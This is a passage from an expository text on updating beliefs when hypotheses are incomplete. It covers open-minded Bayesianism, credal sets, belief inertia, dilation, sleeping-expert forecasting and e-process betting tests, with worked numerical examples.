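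The ratio between the two old hypotheses is still 3.2 million, because the new theory's prior came entirely from the catch-all. Wenmackers and Romeijn defend this by analogy with Bayes' rule. Their second rule keeps the ratios among the old hypotheses when a new one is added, just as conditioning on an observation keeps the ratios among the outcomes it doesn't rule out. This seems right, since thinking of contaminated strips gives the inspector no new information about which kind of kitchen would produce five positives with good strips.

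The ratio applies only to the hypotheses as originally defined, which both assume good strips. If the strips are contaminated, the test results provide no evidence about the kitchen. If contamination is equally likely in clean and unclean kitchens, the overall probability that this one is unclean falls from almost 1 to about 0.51.

The procedure also addresses the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Scientists often count facts they already knew in favour of a new theory. For example, astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein's theory of gravity explained it. But conditioning again on a known fact changes no probabilities, so under Bayes' rule such facts seem unable to support the new theory. They can support it in Wenmackers and Romeijn's procedure, which assigns the new theory a prior retroactively, as if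 before the evidence was known.

One objection is that the inspector learns only what to believe assuming the truth is on her list, not what to believe outright. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation to leave room for new theories. The philosopher John Earman had a different worry in 1992, that successive theories would get ever smaller priors from the catch-all until a new one had hardly any chance. Wenmackers and Romeijn answer that the catch-all's probability can't run out if its prior has no definite value.

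### Theories framed to fit the data

Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, asked whether an open-minded Bayesian's forecasts are still guaranteed to merge with the truth once someone has proposed the true hypothesis. They found that the guarantee holds if the number of new theories is limited, because after the last one the learner is an ordinary Bayesian with a fixed list of hypotheses, but that it can fail if new theories keep arriving forever.

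Convergence fails most easily if the learner may give a new theory any posterior. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the learner already has the true hypothesis. If someone keeps proposing theories on which the next flip is certain to be tails, and the learner gives each one a posterior of 0.15, then the forecast for tails will be at least 0.15 whenever this happens. The true probability of tails is 0.1, so the forecasts never converge to it.

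Giving the catch-all a definite prior limits the total prior that future theories can share, but Sterkenburg and de Heide show that this remedy is not enough. Suppose the coin is fair, and the true hypothesis and the catch-all each have a prior of 0.5. The first new theory takes half of the catch-all's prior, the second takes half of what is left, and so on, so the tenth gets 1/2,048. Now suppose that someone frames the tenth theory twenty flips after the ninth, and designs it to give probability 1 to every flip so far and 0.9 to heads on the next flip, and to treat all later flips as fair. The earlier theories give those twenty flips a probability of about one in a million. The tenth theory therefore becomes hundreds of times as probable as all the others together, and the learner's forecast for heads on the next flip jumps to about 0.9.

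The same thing can happen with the eleventh theory and every later one. Each prior is half the one before, but waiting one more flip makes up for this, because each extra flip halves the probability that the older theories give to the data. Someone can construct such theories for any sequence the coin produces, so in this scenario the forecasts are certain not to converge.

This is surprising because the true hypothesis keeps its prior of 0.5 throughout, which would be more than enough for a learner with a fixed list. A fixed list has to be drawn up before the flips. There are about a million possible sequences of twenty flips, so a learner who listed a theory for each would have to divide the prior among a million theories. The theory that turned out to fit would gain a factor of a million from the data, but it would have started with only a millionth of the prior. A theory framed after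 the flips gets the same gain without having to share the prior with the others. Sterkenburg and de Heide conclude that the real danger is that new theories get too much probability, whereas Earman feared that they would have too little to compete.

### Giving new theories no credit for the past

Sterkenburg and de Heide keep the limited prior and also ignore how well a new theory fits the old data. The learner replaces the probability the new theory gives those data with the probability the learner's own successive forecasts gave them. This treats the new theory as having predicted the old data exactly as well as the learner did, so its posterior on arrival equals its prior. They borrowed this method from research on combining the advice of forecasters who sometimes abstain. In the coin example, the tenth theory would enter with a posterior of about 1/2,000 and move the forecast for heads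 by less than 0.0002.

They prove that this restores convergence. When a new theory takes p from a catch-all with prior τ, the listed hypotheses' total prior rises from 1 − τ to 1 − τ + p, so the share belonging to the older ones is multiplied by

(1 − τ) / (1 − τ + p).

The next theory multiplies it by another such fraction, whose numerator equals the denominator of the one before. In the product of these fractions, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. The last denominator is at most 1, so the product is at least 1 − τ₀, where τ₀ is the catch-all's prior when the true hypothesis is already on the list. If τ₀ is 0.5, the learner's forecasts give the data at least half the probability that the existing list would have given, however many new theories are added. The learner therefore keeps a grain of truth, and the theorem on merging of opinions applies.

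The recovered guarantee is that, with probability 1, the forecast for the next outcome converges to the true probability. This is weaker than ordinary merging, which covers all events in the entire future. Long-range forecasts are harder to analyse because they leave out theories that the learner will admit later. Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture, but do not prove, that the stronger guarantee also holds. Their theorem assumes a rule that determines which theories arrive after each possible sequence of data, and with what priors, though the learner need not know the rule. They acknowledge that this assumption may fit badly with open-ended discovery, but they show that even for an ordinary Bayesian, the sequences on which the forecasts converge depend on the other hypotheses and their priors.

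The drawback of this solution is that old evidence no longer supports new theories, and Wenmackers and Romeijn wanted to explain how it does. With the priors in the table, the contaminated-strips theory would enter with a posterior of 0.012 instead of 0.987. Each further positive test would multiply its odds against the unclean kitchen by five, so contamination would become the more probable explanation after three more tests (0.61) and reach 0.975 after five. The inspector can easily test more dishes, but in other fields new evidence may take decades to arrive. The rule also treats a theory adjusted to fit the known facts the same as one that explained them without adjustment, though scientists usually give the second more credit. Since convergence is at risk only if new theories never stop arriving, a learner who expects just a few has little reason to give up the support of old evidence.

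### Theories that remain incomplete

Neither version determines when the learner should admit a new theory. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest that a statistical measure of how badly the current theories predict could trigger the search for one, but they leave this outside their model. The catch-all's posterior can't be the trigger because it depends on the unknown x.

A more basic limitation is that a new theory must be complete before the learner can use it. Suppose a colleague notices that the inspector's test results come in matching pairs and proposes the repeated-bits hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn allow a hypothesis to be a set of distributions, but the inspector would again need a prior over this hypothesis's completions to get a definite likelihood from it. Sterkenburg and de Heide's device does not remove this difficulty, because it supplies the missing probabilities only for data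 that came before the theory. For later data, the theory must itself give a probability for every result, including the first in each pair.

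## Updating every distribution in the set

The methods so far try to complete an incomplete hypothesis. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley rejected that aim. They held that when the evidence doesn't settle a probability, a rational person has no single probability to give, and should keep the whole credal set and update each distribution in it separately.

One argument for using a set of distributions is that it can show how much evidence supports a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred flips with a coin nobody has flipped. A Bayesian who treats the two sides alike gives heads a probability of 1/2 for both coins, though only the first coin's number rests on evidence. A credal set can give heads a probability of about 1/2 for the tested coin and the whole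 interval from 0 to 1 for the untested one.

An orthodox Bayesian can answer that the difference appears in later updates. Under Laplace's rule, one more head raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.67 for the untried coin, but only to 0.505 for a coin with fifty heads in a hundred flips. This answer represents the weight of the evidence, but it doesn't explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the tested coin, since the two bets have the same expected value.

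Another argument is that a single distribution cannot express ignorance in a way that doesn't depend on how we describe the problem. Suppose we know only that an ice crystal stays in a cloud for between one and three hours. If we give equal intervals of time equal probabilities, the crystal has a 1/2 chance of falling out within two hours. But we could also describe the crystal by its rate of fall, which is inversely proportional to the time. If we give equal intervals of that rate equal probabilities, the chance is 3/4. The set of all distributions is the same under both descriptions.

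### The generalized Bayes rule

Walley's rule for updating a credal set is to condition each member on the observation and report the smallest and largest results. For an event A and an observation B, with P ranging over the set, the generalized Bayes rule is

lower P(A | B) = min P(A and B) / P(B)

upper P(A | B) = max P(A and B) / P(B).

The noisy sensor outputs a, b or c, each with probability at least 0.1. If we learn that the next symbol is not c, the updated probability of a ranges from 1/9 to 8/9 across the set. The lowest value comes from the distribution that gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, since 0.1/0.9 = 1/9.

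The rule as stated requires every member to give B a positive probability. The repeated-bits hypothesis fails this requirement at the first bit, because some completions rule out the value observed. The usual remedy is the regular extension, which *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) defines as conditioning only the members that gave the observation a positive probability. If the first bit is a one, every remaining member gives probability 1 to the second bit also being a one, while the probability that the third bit is a one still ranges from 0 to 1 across members. The rule therefore yields exactly the incomplete hypothesis's own predictions for a learner who already accepts that hypothesis.

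Walley uses prices to argue for the rule. De Cooman and Zaffalon explain in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* that a lower expectation can represent the highest price at which someone is willing to buy a gamble. Such prices are coherent if they meet three conditions: the price of a gamble is at least its smallest payoff, the price of two gambles together is at least the sum of their separate prices, and multiplying the stakes by any positive number multiplies the price by the same number. The price systems that meet these conditions are exactly the lower expectations of credal sets.

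Now consider a purchase that both sides cancel unless B occurs. If the gamble pays X and costs r, the buyer gains X − r when B occurs and nothing otherwise. The highest acceptable price is the r that solves

lower E[1_B × (X − r)] = 0,

where 1_B is 1 if B occurs and 0 if not. As *2-coherent and 2-convex Conditional Lower Previsions* (2016) notes, the solution is unique for coherent prices when B has positive lower probability. At that solution, every member of the set gives X a conditional expectation of at least r, and some member gives it exactly r, so r is the value that the generalized Bayes rule produces.

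In the sensor example, a buyer should pay at most 11p for a ticket that pays a pound if the symbol is a, with the sale cancelled if it is c. The buyer values the transaction at its lower expectation under their own credal set, which is −8p at a price of 20p and 1p at a price of 10p. Paying 20p or refusing to pay 10p would therefore go against their own valuation.

All these prices are set before the observation. To draw conclusions about beliefs afterwards, Walley needed a further assumption, which *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) calls his Updating Principle. It requires people to offer the same price for the cancellable purchase as they now plan to offer for an ordinary one if they learn only that B has occurred. Someone can accept the argument about cancellable bets but reject this principle.

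### How an interval narrows

The imprecise Dirichlet model is the best-known example of learning well with this rule. Walley designed it in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* for problems such as predicting the colour of the next marble drawn from a bag whose contents are completely unknown.

With only two outcomes, success and failure, each prior in the set has the same effect as a number of imaginary earlier trials. Let s be the number of imaginary trials and t the proportion that were successes. After a successes in n real trials, this prior gives the next trial a success probability of (a + st)/(n + s). Laplace's rule is the case where s is 2 and t is 1/2. Walley fixed s but allowed every t between 0 and 1, so the interval is

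a/(n + s) to (a + s)/(n + s).

Before any data, this interval runs from 0 to 1. With s = 2, seven successes in ten trials give an interval from 7/12 to 9/12, or 0.58 to 0.75. After 70 successes in 100 trials, it runs from 0.69 to 0.71. Its width is always s/(n + s), so the first s observations halve it. The model can start from complete ignorance about the next trial and still learn quickly because each prior has the weight of only two imaginary trials, so a few successes substantially raise the predicted chance of success even under the prior most weighted toward failure.

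The interval also doesn't depend on how one lists the possibilities. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) works through Walley's example of six marbles that come out blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. Laplace's method gives the next marble a 2/8 chance of being red if the categories are "red" and "other", but 2/9 if they are "red", "blue" and "green", and the chance keeps falling as one adds colours. Walley's interval is 1/8 to 3/8 in every case.

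The same model can capture the repeated-bits pattern if the learner treats each pair as a trial and a match as a success. After ten matches, the probability that the next pair matches is at least 10/12, and after a hundred it is at least 0.98. But the learner must already have decided to look at pairs. For earlier pairs to be informative about later ones, the learner must also treat the pairs as exchangeable, meaning that sequences with the same number of matches are equally probable whatever their order.

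### Why an interval may never narrow

The number s is a choice, and Bernard explains why neither extreme is acceptable. If s is close to zero, a single red marble makes the learner almost certain that the next will be red. If s is 2,000, seven successes in ten trials leave an interval from 0.003 to 0.999. If s has no upper limit, the set in effect contains every possible prior over the coin's bias, and the interval stays at 0 to 1 however much data the learner sees. Bernard summarizes this result as "You never learn anything!", and philosophers call it belief inertia.

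A set of priors can fail to learn even when nearly every prior in it does. Any prior that spreads some probability over every bias will eventually converge on the true one, but some take longer than others. For any amount of data, the set contains priors so concentrated that they have hardly changed.

Suppose the evidence favours H over its only rival by a factor of 1,024, and the set contains every prior for H strictly between 0 and 1. A member that started at one in 100,000 ends at about 0.01. Every value strictly between 0 and 1 is still the posterior of some member, so the interval is no narrower than before. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) shows that the generalized Bayes rule cannot update without prior information, however informative the data are.

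This did not trouble Walley, who thought complete ignorance was a trivial state that nobody should expect to be useful. Evidence can still narrow a set of priors that is close to complete ignorance. If the priors for H run from 0.01 to 0.99, the same evidence moves the interval to between 0.91 and 0.99999. The philosopher Susanna Rinard went further and argued that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief.

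These answers work mathematically, but they weaken one of the main reasons for using credal sets. Many people were drawn to them by the idea that beliefs should reflect only the evidence. As *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* explains, the ways out of inertia seem to conflict with that idea again. No evidence gives the learner a reason to set s at 2 or to exclude priors below 0.01. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder argues that this is a general problem for anyone who wants the set to include every distribution compatible with the evidence. The philosopher Seamus Bradley defends credal sets on different grounds. He asks that beliefs be coherent, allow learning and not depend on irrelevant details of presentation, and he argues that some credal sets meet these criteria better than single distributions. The imprecise Dirichlet model supports his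 argument, since it assumes less than Laplace's rule (it fixes s but not t) and still allows learning.

An interval may also stay wide because the hypothesis doesn't link the probabilities in one round to those in the next. The noisy-sensor hypothesis lets the probabilities change every round, so even after a million a's in a row, the probability that the next symbol is a can still be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.8. The updating rule is working correctly here, because the hypothesis allows that whole range. A problem does arise when the learner wants to know whether the hypothesis is true.

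Suppose a learner gives equal priors to the repeated-bits hypothesis and the fair coin, and keeps one distribution for each completion of the hypothesis. At first, the probability that the next pair will match is exactly 0.75 under every distribution. After ten matching pairs, the posterior of the repeated-bits hypothesis ranges from 0 to 0.999999, depending on the completion, so the probability that the eleventh pair will match ranges from 0.5 to almost 1. The lower probability of a match has therefore fallen from 0.75 to 0.5, even though the hypothesis correctly predicted all ten matches.

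This doesn't happen when the rival also leaves the odd-numbered bits open and each distribution in the set assigns those bits the same probabilities under both hypotheses. Those probabilities then cancel, so every distribution gives the same Bayes factor. The generalized Bayes rule can therefore compare incomplete hypotheses, but only to the extent that the distributions in the set agree on how strongly the data favour one over the other.

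### Dilation

In the comparison with the fair coin, observing just the first bit changes the probability that the second bit matches it from exactly 0.75 to an interval from 0.5 to 0.83, whether the first bit is a zero or a one. A probability interval is said to dilate when every possible observation widens it.

The standard example uses two coins. X is fair, and Y is an independent coin with an unknown probability θ of heads. Someone flips both out of sight and reveals only whether they match. Before the report, X has a probability of 1/2 of being heads. Afterwards,

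P(X is heads | match) = ½θ / (½θ + ½(1 − θ)) = θ

P(X is heads | no match) = 1 − θ.

Since θ can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the probability that the fair coin landed heads, whichever report the learner hears.

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that dilation shows something is wrong with credal sets. If you know that tomorrow you will have an interval from 0 to 1 whatever you learn, he reasoned, you should have that interval today. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation also conflicts with a Bayesian result, due to Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good, that free information is worth having before a decision. Before hearing the report, a learner who values bets by their lower expectation would pay up to 50p for a ticket worth £1 if X is heads. After hearing it, they would pay nothing, so they might pay not to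 hear it.

Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved in 1993 that if observing B dilates the probability of an event A, the credal set must contain a distribution under which A and B are independent. Observing B raises the upper probability of A, so B must be evidence for A under some distribution in the set. It also lowers the lower probability, so B must be evidence against A under another. As the weight in an average of these two distributions shifts from the first to the second, P(A and B) − P(A)P(B) changes from positive to negative. At some point it is zero, and there A and B are independent. In the coin example, this distribution has θ = 1/2.

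This result also suggests a reply to White. The report is relevant to X unless Y is fair, even though it seems irrelevant. If Y almost always lands heads, a match is good evidence that X landed heads, and if Y almost always lands tails, a match is good evidence that X landed tails. A learner who doesn't know Y's bias knows that the report is probably informative, but not whether it favors heads or tails. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the credal set to a committee whose members hold different views about Y. After the report they disagree about X, though none of them has reasoned badly.

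White's argument from tomorrow's beliefs is also weaker than it looks. Each member satisfies his requirement, because a match has probability 1/2 whatever θ is, and the average of θ and 1 − θ is 1/2. The two reports produce the same interval but different sets. For example, the member with θ = 0.9 assigns probability 0.9 to X being heads after a match and 0.1 after a mismatch. The learner doesn't know in advance which set the report will produce, so there is no single future state to adopt now.

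Others reply that the problem is not special to credal sets. Hart and Titelbaum argue that learning "X if and only if Y" has unintuitive effects even with precise probabilities. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that a much broader class of theories also allows rational people to become less opinionated as they gather evidence.

Sometimes the widening is plainly right. De Cooman and Zaffalon consider a medical test that never errs, for a disease with a prior probability of 0.01. The result is missing, and nobody knows why. If results go missing only when they are positive, the patient certainly has the disease, so we can't simply keep the probability at 0.01. With no assumption about the cause, the probability of disease can be anything from 0 to 1. Even a rough assumption narrows this range a great deal. If positive results are between a tenth and ten times as likely to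 go missing as negative ones, the probability lies between 0.001 and 0.092.

Dilation is therefore defensible as an account of what the observation implies, but it undermines the use of an interval's width to measure the weight of evidence. The fair coin's probability was precise before the report and became vague when the report added evidence. Collecting more data does not always remove dilation, since *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that in some models it appears even in the limit of large samples.

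### Discarding members that predicted badly

The generalized Bayes rule keeps every distribution that gave the data a probability above zero, including those that barely change in response to data and those that are badly wrong. In 1993, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler studied a stricter rule, the maximum-likelihood update, which keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability and then conditions them on it.

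Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that for an important class of credal sets this agrees with an older rule that Arthur Dempster had introduced in the 1960s. Dempster's rule divides one maximum by another:

upper P(A | B) = max P(A and B) / max P(B).

The generalized Bayes rule takes the maximum of the ratio, so a single member must supply both the numerator and the denominator. In Dempster's rule, they may come from different members. The class for which the two discarding rules agree consists of sets in which some member always achieves both maxima at once. (Technically, the lower probability must be a convex capacity, which means that the lower probabilities of two events never add up to more than those of their union and their intersection.)

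Discarding distributions can turn complete ignorance into a precise probability, as in an example that Gong and Meng take from Andrew Gelman. A boxer is about to fight a wrestler, and nobody has any idea who will win. Someone also flips a fair coin. A witness then reports that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. If the credal set allows any relationship between coin and fight, the report has its highest probability, 1, under the members in which the boxer wins exactly when the coin lands heads. The rule keeps only those members, so the boxer's chance of winning becomes exactly 1/2. The opposite report would have had the same effect. Gong and Meng call this contraction. It is the reverse of dilation and equally suspicious, because the rule gets its precise number by discarding every member in which the fight has nothing to do with the coin.

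If the learner assumes from the start that the coin and the fight are independent, every distribution in the set assigns the report a probability of 1/2. The maximum-likelihood update then discards none of them, and the coin's probability dilates exactly as before. So the rule prevents dilation only when the distributions assign different probabilities to the observation.

Keeping only the distributions that gave the data the highest probability works better against inertia, but it can discard members too soon. After a single head from an unknown coin, only the bias that makes heads certain survives. If the learner has permanently discarded the rest, a tail on the next flip leaves the set empty. In 2007, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a milder rule, which keeps every member that gave the data at least α times the highest probability any member gave, where α is a threshold between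 0 and 1. They apply the rule to the original set each time, using all the data so far, so a member that did badly at first can come back.

The table shows the probability that an unknown coin will land heads next if 70% of the flips so far were heads. Two of the columns use all priors over the bias, one with the generalized Bayes rule and one with a threshold of 0.1.

| Flips | Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 2 | All priors, generalized Bayes rule | All priors, threshold 0.1 |
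|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.58 to 0.75 | 0 to 1 | 0.37 to 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.69 to 0.71 | 0 to 1 | 0.60 to 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.699 to 0.701 | 0 to 1 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

With the threshold, the learner starts with every prior and still learns. Like the imprecise Dirichlet model, this method requires an arbitrary choice, since the evidence does not determine α. But the choice is how much poor prediction to tolerate rather than which priors to admit.

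### A hypothesis that predicts nothing

Discarding works for the coin because no bias fits every sequence well, but an incomplete hypothesis can. The best-case likelihood of a hypothesis is the highest probability that any of its completions assigns to the data. The empty hypothesis allows every distribution, so its best-case likelihood is always 1, the highest possible value.

A learner who compares hypotheses by their best-case likelihoods will reject true hypotheses in favour of the empty one. Suppose a coin is fair, and the learner starts with a prior of 0.999 on the fair-coin hypothesis and 0.001 on the empty hypothesis. Any sequence of twenty flips has a likelihood of about one in a million under the fair-coin hypothesis and a best-case likelihood of 1 under the empty hypothesis. After twenty flips, the learner will therefore consider the empty hypothesis about a thousand times as probable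 as the true one, whatever the sequence.

However many pairs match, the repeated-bits hypothesis never gains an advantage over the empty one, even with a threshold. Suppose each has a prior of 1/2, and let a and b be the probabilities that their completions give the data. The posterior of the repeated-bits hypothesis is a/(a + b), and the learner keeps the pair of completions if (a + b)/2 is at least α. As long as every pair matches, a and b can each take any value from 0 to 1, however long the sequence. At any length, the posterior therefore ranges from 0 to 1 if α = 0.1, and from 0.44 to 0.56 if α = 0.9.

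The same problem arises whenever one hypothesis is a weaker version of another, so leaving the empty hypothesis off the list would not solve it. For example, "every fourth bit repeats the one before it" makes half as many predictions as the repeated-bits hypothesis. Its completions include all those of the repeated-bits hypothesis, so the weaker hypothesis's best-case likelihood can never be lower. The learner could give the more informative hypothesis a higher prior, but a million correct predictions would leave the odds between the two unchanged.

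## Scoring a hypothesis only on what it predicts

Nearly all the methods described so far require the probability that each hypothesis assigns to the whole data set. In the 1990s, computer scientists who study prediction began to score a predictor only in the rounds when it made a prediction, and only against others that predicted in the same rounds.

In *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, Freund, Schapire and colleagues (1997) call such a predictor a specialist. It is awake when it predicts and asleep when it abstains. One of their motivating problems was sorting news articles by topic, with a vocabulary of about 100,000 words. The word "goalkeeper" is a good guide to an article's topic only if the article contains it, so a specialist for that word is awake only when the word appears. The repeated-bits hypothesis is also a specialist, awake only for the even-numbered bits.

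### How the weights change

Each specialist starts with a prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. Every round then has three steps.

1. The learner's forecast is the average of the forecasts of the specialists that are awake, weighted by their current weights.
2. Once the outcome is known, the learner multiplies the weight of each awake specialist by the probability that specialist gave the outcome, divided by the probability the learner gave it.
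3. The sleepers keep their weights.

The second step applies Bayes' rule only to the awake specialists. Those that predicted better than the average gain weight from those that predicted worse, and the combined weight of the awake specialists stays the same.

The guarantee concerns log loss, which is −ln of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 1/2 costs ln 2, or about 0.69, and a correct forecast made with certainty costs nothing. Take a specialist with prior weight w. Its weight changes only in the rounds in which it is awake, so at any later time the weight equals

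w × (product of the specialist's probabilities) / (product of the learner's probabilities),

with both products taken over those rounds. No weight can exceed 1. Taking logarithms gives

learner's log loss − specialist's log loss ≤ ln(1/w),

again counting only the rounds in which the specialist is awake. The derivation assumes nothing about where the data come from. An adversary may choose the outcomes, the specialists' forecasts and even which specialists are awake.

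In the repeated-bits example, suppose the rival is a fair coin, which is always awake, and each hypothesis has a prior of 1/2. On the odd-numbered bits, only the coin is awake, so the forecast is 1/2 and the weights do not change. On the even-numbered bits, both are awake, so the first forecast of a match is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. The table shows what happens if every pair matches.

| Pair | Forecast that the bits match | Specialist's weight afterwards | Total log loss on even-numbered bits |
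|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.288 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 0.470 |
| 3 | 9/10 | 8/9 | 0.575 |
| 4 | 17/18 | 16/17 | 0.633 |
| 10 | 1,025/1,026 | 1,024/1,025 | 0.692 |

The total never reaches ln 2 ≈ 0.693, however long the sequence. After ten matches, the odds in favour of the specialist are exactly 1,024 to 1, the figure that seemed intuitively right at the start. This calculation doesn't require choosing a completion for the odd-numbered bits, and the table would be the same whatever those bits were.

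A small prior does little harm. If the specialist starts with a weight of one in a million, the learner's total loss on the even-numbered bits is at most 13.8, however many others are on the list. The learner therefore gives the correct even-numbered bit a probability below one half at most 19 times. However, somebody has to put the specialist on the list. Solomonoff's mixture finds the pattern without that help, but its total error has no such limit.

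### What the weights mean

The algorithm produces exactly the same forecasts and weights as ordinary Bayesian updating over the whole list if we credit each sleeping specialist with the learner's own forecast. This is because a sleeping specialist then does neither better nor worse than the average. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) calls this the "abstention trick" and credits it to Chernov and Vovk, whose *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) extends the guarantee for specialists to other loss functions. Sterkenburg and de Heide's rule for new theories is the same trick, with each theory asleep until someone proposes it.

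An orthodox Bayesian could therefore say that using specialists is just another way of choosing a completion. That is true, but this completion depends on what else is on the list, so a specialist's weight isn't a degree of belief in the usual sense. For example, if we add the empty hypothesis to the list and give each of the three a prior of 1/3, the empty hypothesis is always asleep and keeps its 1/3 forever, while the repeated-bits hypothesis takes over the coin's share and approaches 2/3. If these weights were degrees of belief, the odds of the repeated-bits hypothesis against the empty one would be only two to one after a million correct predictions, which is too low. The forecasts don't change, because the empty hypothesis never contributes to them. For the even-numbered bits they are still 3/4, 5/6, 9/10 and so on.

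A specialist's weight measures its influence in the rounds when it is awake. When a learner compares best-case likelihoods, the empty hypothesis crowds out true ones. Using these weights instead is enough to prevent that.

### Specialists that take turns

Several specialists can together replace one complete hypothesis. Freund and colleagues consider a learner who predicts each bit from the ten bits before it. A complete hypothesis is a table with a prediction for each of the 1,024 possible contexts, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ tables. The learner could instead keep 2,048 specialists, one for each pair of context and prediction. Only the two for the current context are awake in any round, and the bound on the learner's expected number of mistakes is the same as if the learner had kept a weight for every table.

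The bound improves when specialists are considered as a group. Suppose there are m specialists with equal priors, and exactly one member of a group of k is awake in each round. Adding up the individual bounds gives an excess log loss of at most k ln m. But the k final weights sum to at most 1, so they can't all be close to 1, and taking this into account reduces the bound to k ln(m/k).

The specialists in a team can also cover different periods. If one forecaster is best for the first thousand rounds and another for the next thousand, the learner can include specialists of the form "forecaster i is right from round s to round t", each of which is an incomplete hypothesis about that stretch of the data. The list is infinite, but Freund and colleagues found a way to run it while storing only one weight per forecaster. Their bound was slightly worse than that of the best earlier method, which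 had to be given the length of the sequence and the number of switches between forecasters in advance.

Infinite lists of predictors are still in use. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) gives predictor number e, counting from zero, a prior of 1/((e + 1)(e + 2)), and the learner never has to compute what the sleeping predictors would have predicted. Because the paper counts expected mistakes instead of log loss, the guaranteed limit on the learner's excess mistakes over a given predictor grows like the square root of the number of rounds. Under log loss, the excess stays below a fixed limit.

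### Hypotheses that give only a range

A specialist can abstain on some steps, but when it is awake it must give a probability for every possible value of the next observation, so it can't predict just one feature of that observation. Kosoy notes that for predicting one step ahead, the repeated-bits hypothesis is a special case of sleeping experts, but the hypothesis "the next symbol is odd", with symbols 0 to 3, is not.

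Splitting each symbol into two steps, first whether it is odd and then whether it is at least 2, does not solve this problem when hypotheses concern different features. A specialist for oddness would wake only for the first step. But suppose one hypothesis gives "odd" a probability of 0.9 and another gives "at least 2" a probability of 0.9. If the first step shows that the symbol is odd, the second hypothesis allows any probability from 0 to 1 that it is 3 rather than 1. Reversing the steps creates the same problem for the first hypothesis. The noisy-sensor hypothesis is harder still to score because it gives only ranges at either step.

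Betting against a hypothesis requires less knowledge than forecasting from it. The bettor needs only a wager that would not be profitable on average if the hypothesis were true, and doesn't need to know exactly what the hypothesis predicts.

### Wealth as evidence

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys a theory of testing built on this idea. A bettor starts with one pound, may never go into debt, and bets on each observation before seeing it. The bettor's wealth is an *e-process* for a hypothesis if its expected value is at most 1 under every completion, whenever the bettor decides to stop. Equivalently, the bettor plays a separate fair game against each completion, all with the same observations, and is credited with no more than the smallest of the winnings.

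Suppose the hypothesis under test is that each even-numbered bit matches the one before it with probability at most 0.6, and the rival is that it matches with probability at least 0.9. Neither hypothesis restricts the odd-numbered bits, and under both the probability may vary from pair to pair. Let every match multiply the bettor's wealth by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and every mismatch by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If the next pair matches with probability q, the expected factor is

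1.5q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 1.25q,

which is at most 1 whenever q is at most 0.6. The wealth is therefore an e-process, whatever happens on the odd-numbered bits. After 18 matches and 2 mismatches it is 1.5¹⁸ × 0.25² ≈ 92.

In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville proved an inequality that converts this number into a bound on the probability of error. Under any completion of the tested hypothesis, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. If the hypothesis is true, a bettor therefore has at most a 1.1% chance of reaching 92, however they decide when to stop. Most classical tests lack this protection, which researchers often need. Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data.

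The same bet in reverse tests "at least 0.9" against "at most 0.6". Each match multiplies the wealth by 2/3, and each mismatch multiplies it by 4. The expected factor is 4 − (10/3)q, which is at most 1 whenever q is at least 0.9. After the same twenty pairs, the wealth is 1/92. These two incomplete hypotheses therefore have a single ratio that works much like a Bayes factor for complete ones.

A bet can be safe under every completion of one hypothesis and profitable under every completion of another only if the two sets of completions don't overlap. For example, "each even-numbered bit repeats the one before" and "the odd-numbered bits alternate" can both be true of one process, so no such bet exists for them. Nobody can bet profitably against the empty hypothesis either, because for any outcome, one of its completions makes that outcome certain, so a safe bet can never pay out more than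 the stake.

### The hardest pair to tell apart

The factors 1.5 and 0.25 come from comparing exactly 0.9 with exactly 0.6, the two completions that are hardest to tell apart. Statisticians call them a *least favourable pair*, and *Optimal e-variables under constraints* (2026) gives the intuition: a test calibrated for this pair makes errors no more often against any other members of the two sets.

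Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, proved that such a pair exists if both sets have lower probabilities that are convex capacities. The test with the best worst-case performance is then an ordinary likelihood-ratio test between its two members. Convexity is also the condition under which the maximum-likelihood update agrees with Dempster's rule. Huber and Strassen showed that convexity is, in a certain sense, necessary for the pair to exist, and Bednarski (1982) gave a related converse. Augustin later extended the theory to more general intervals of probability.

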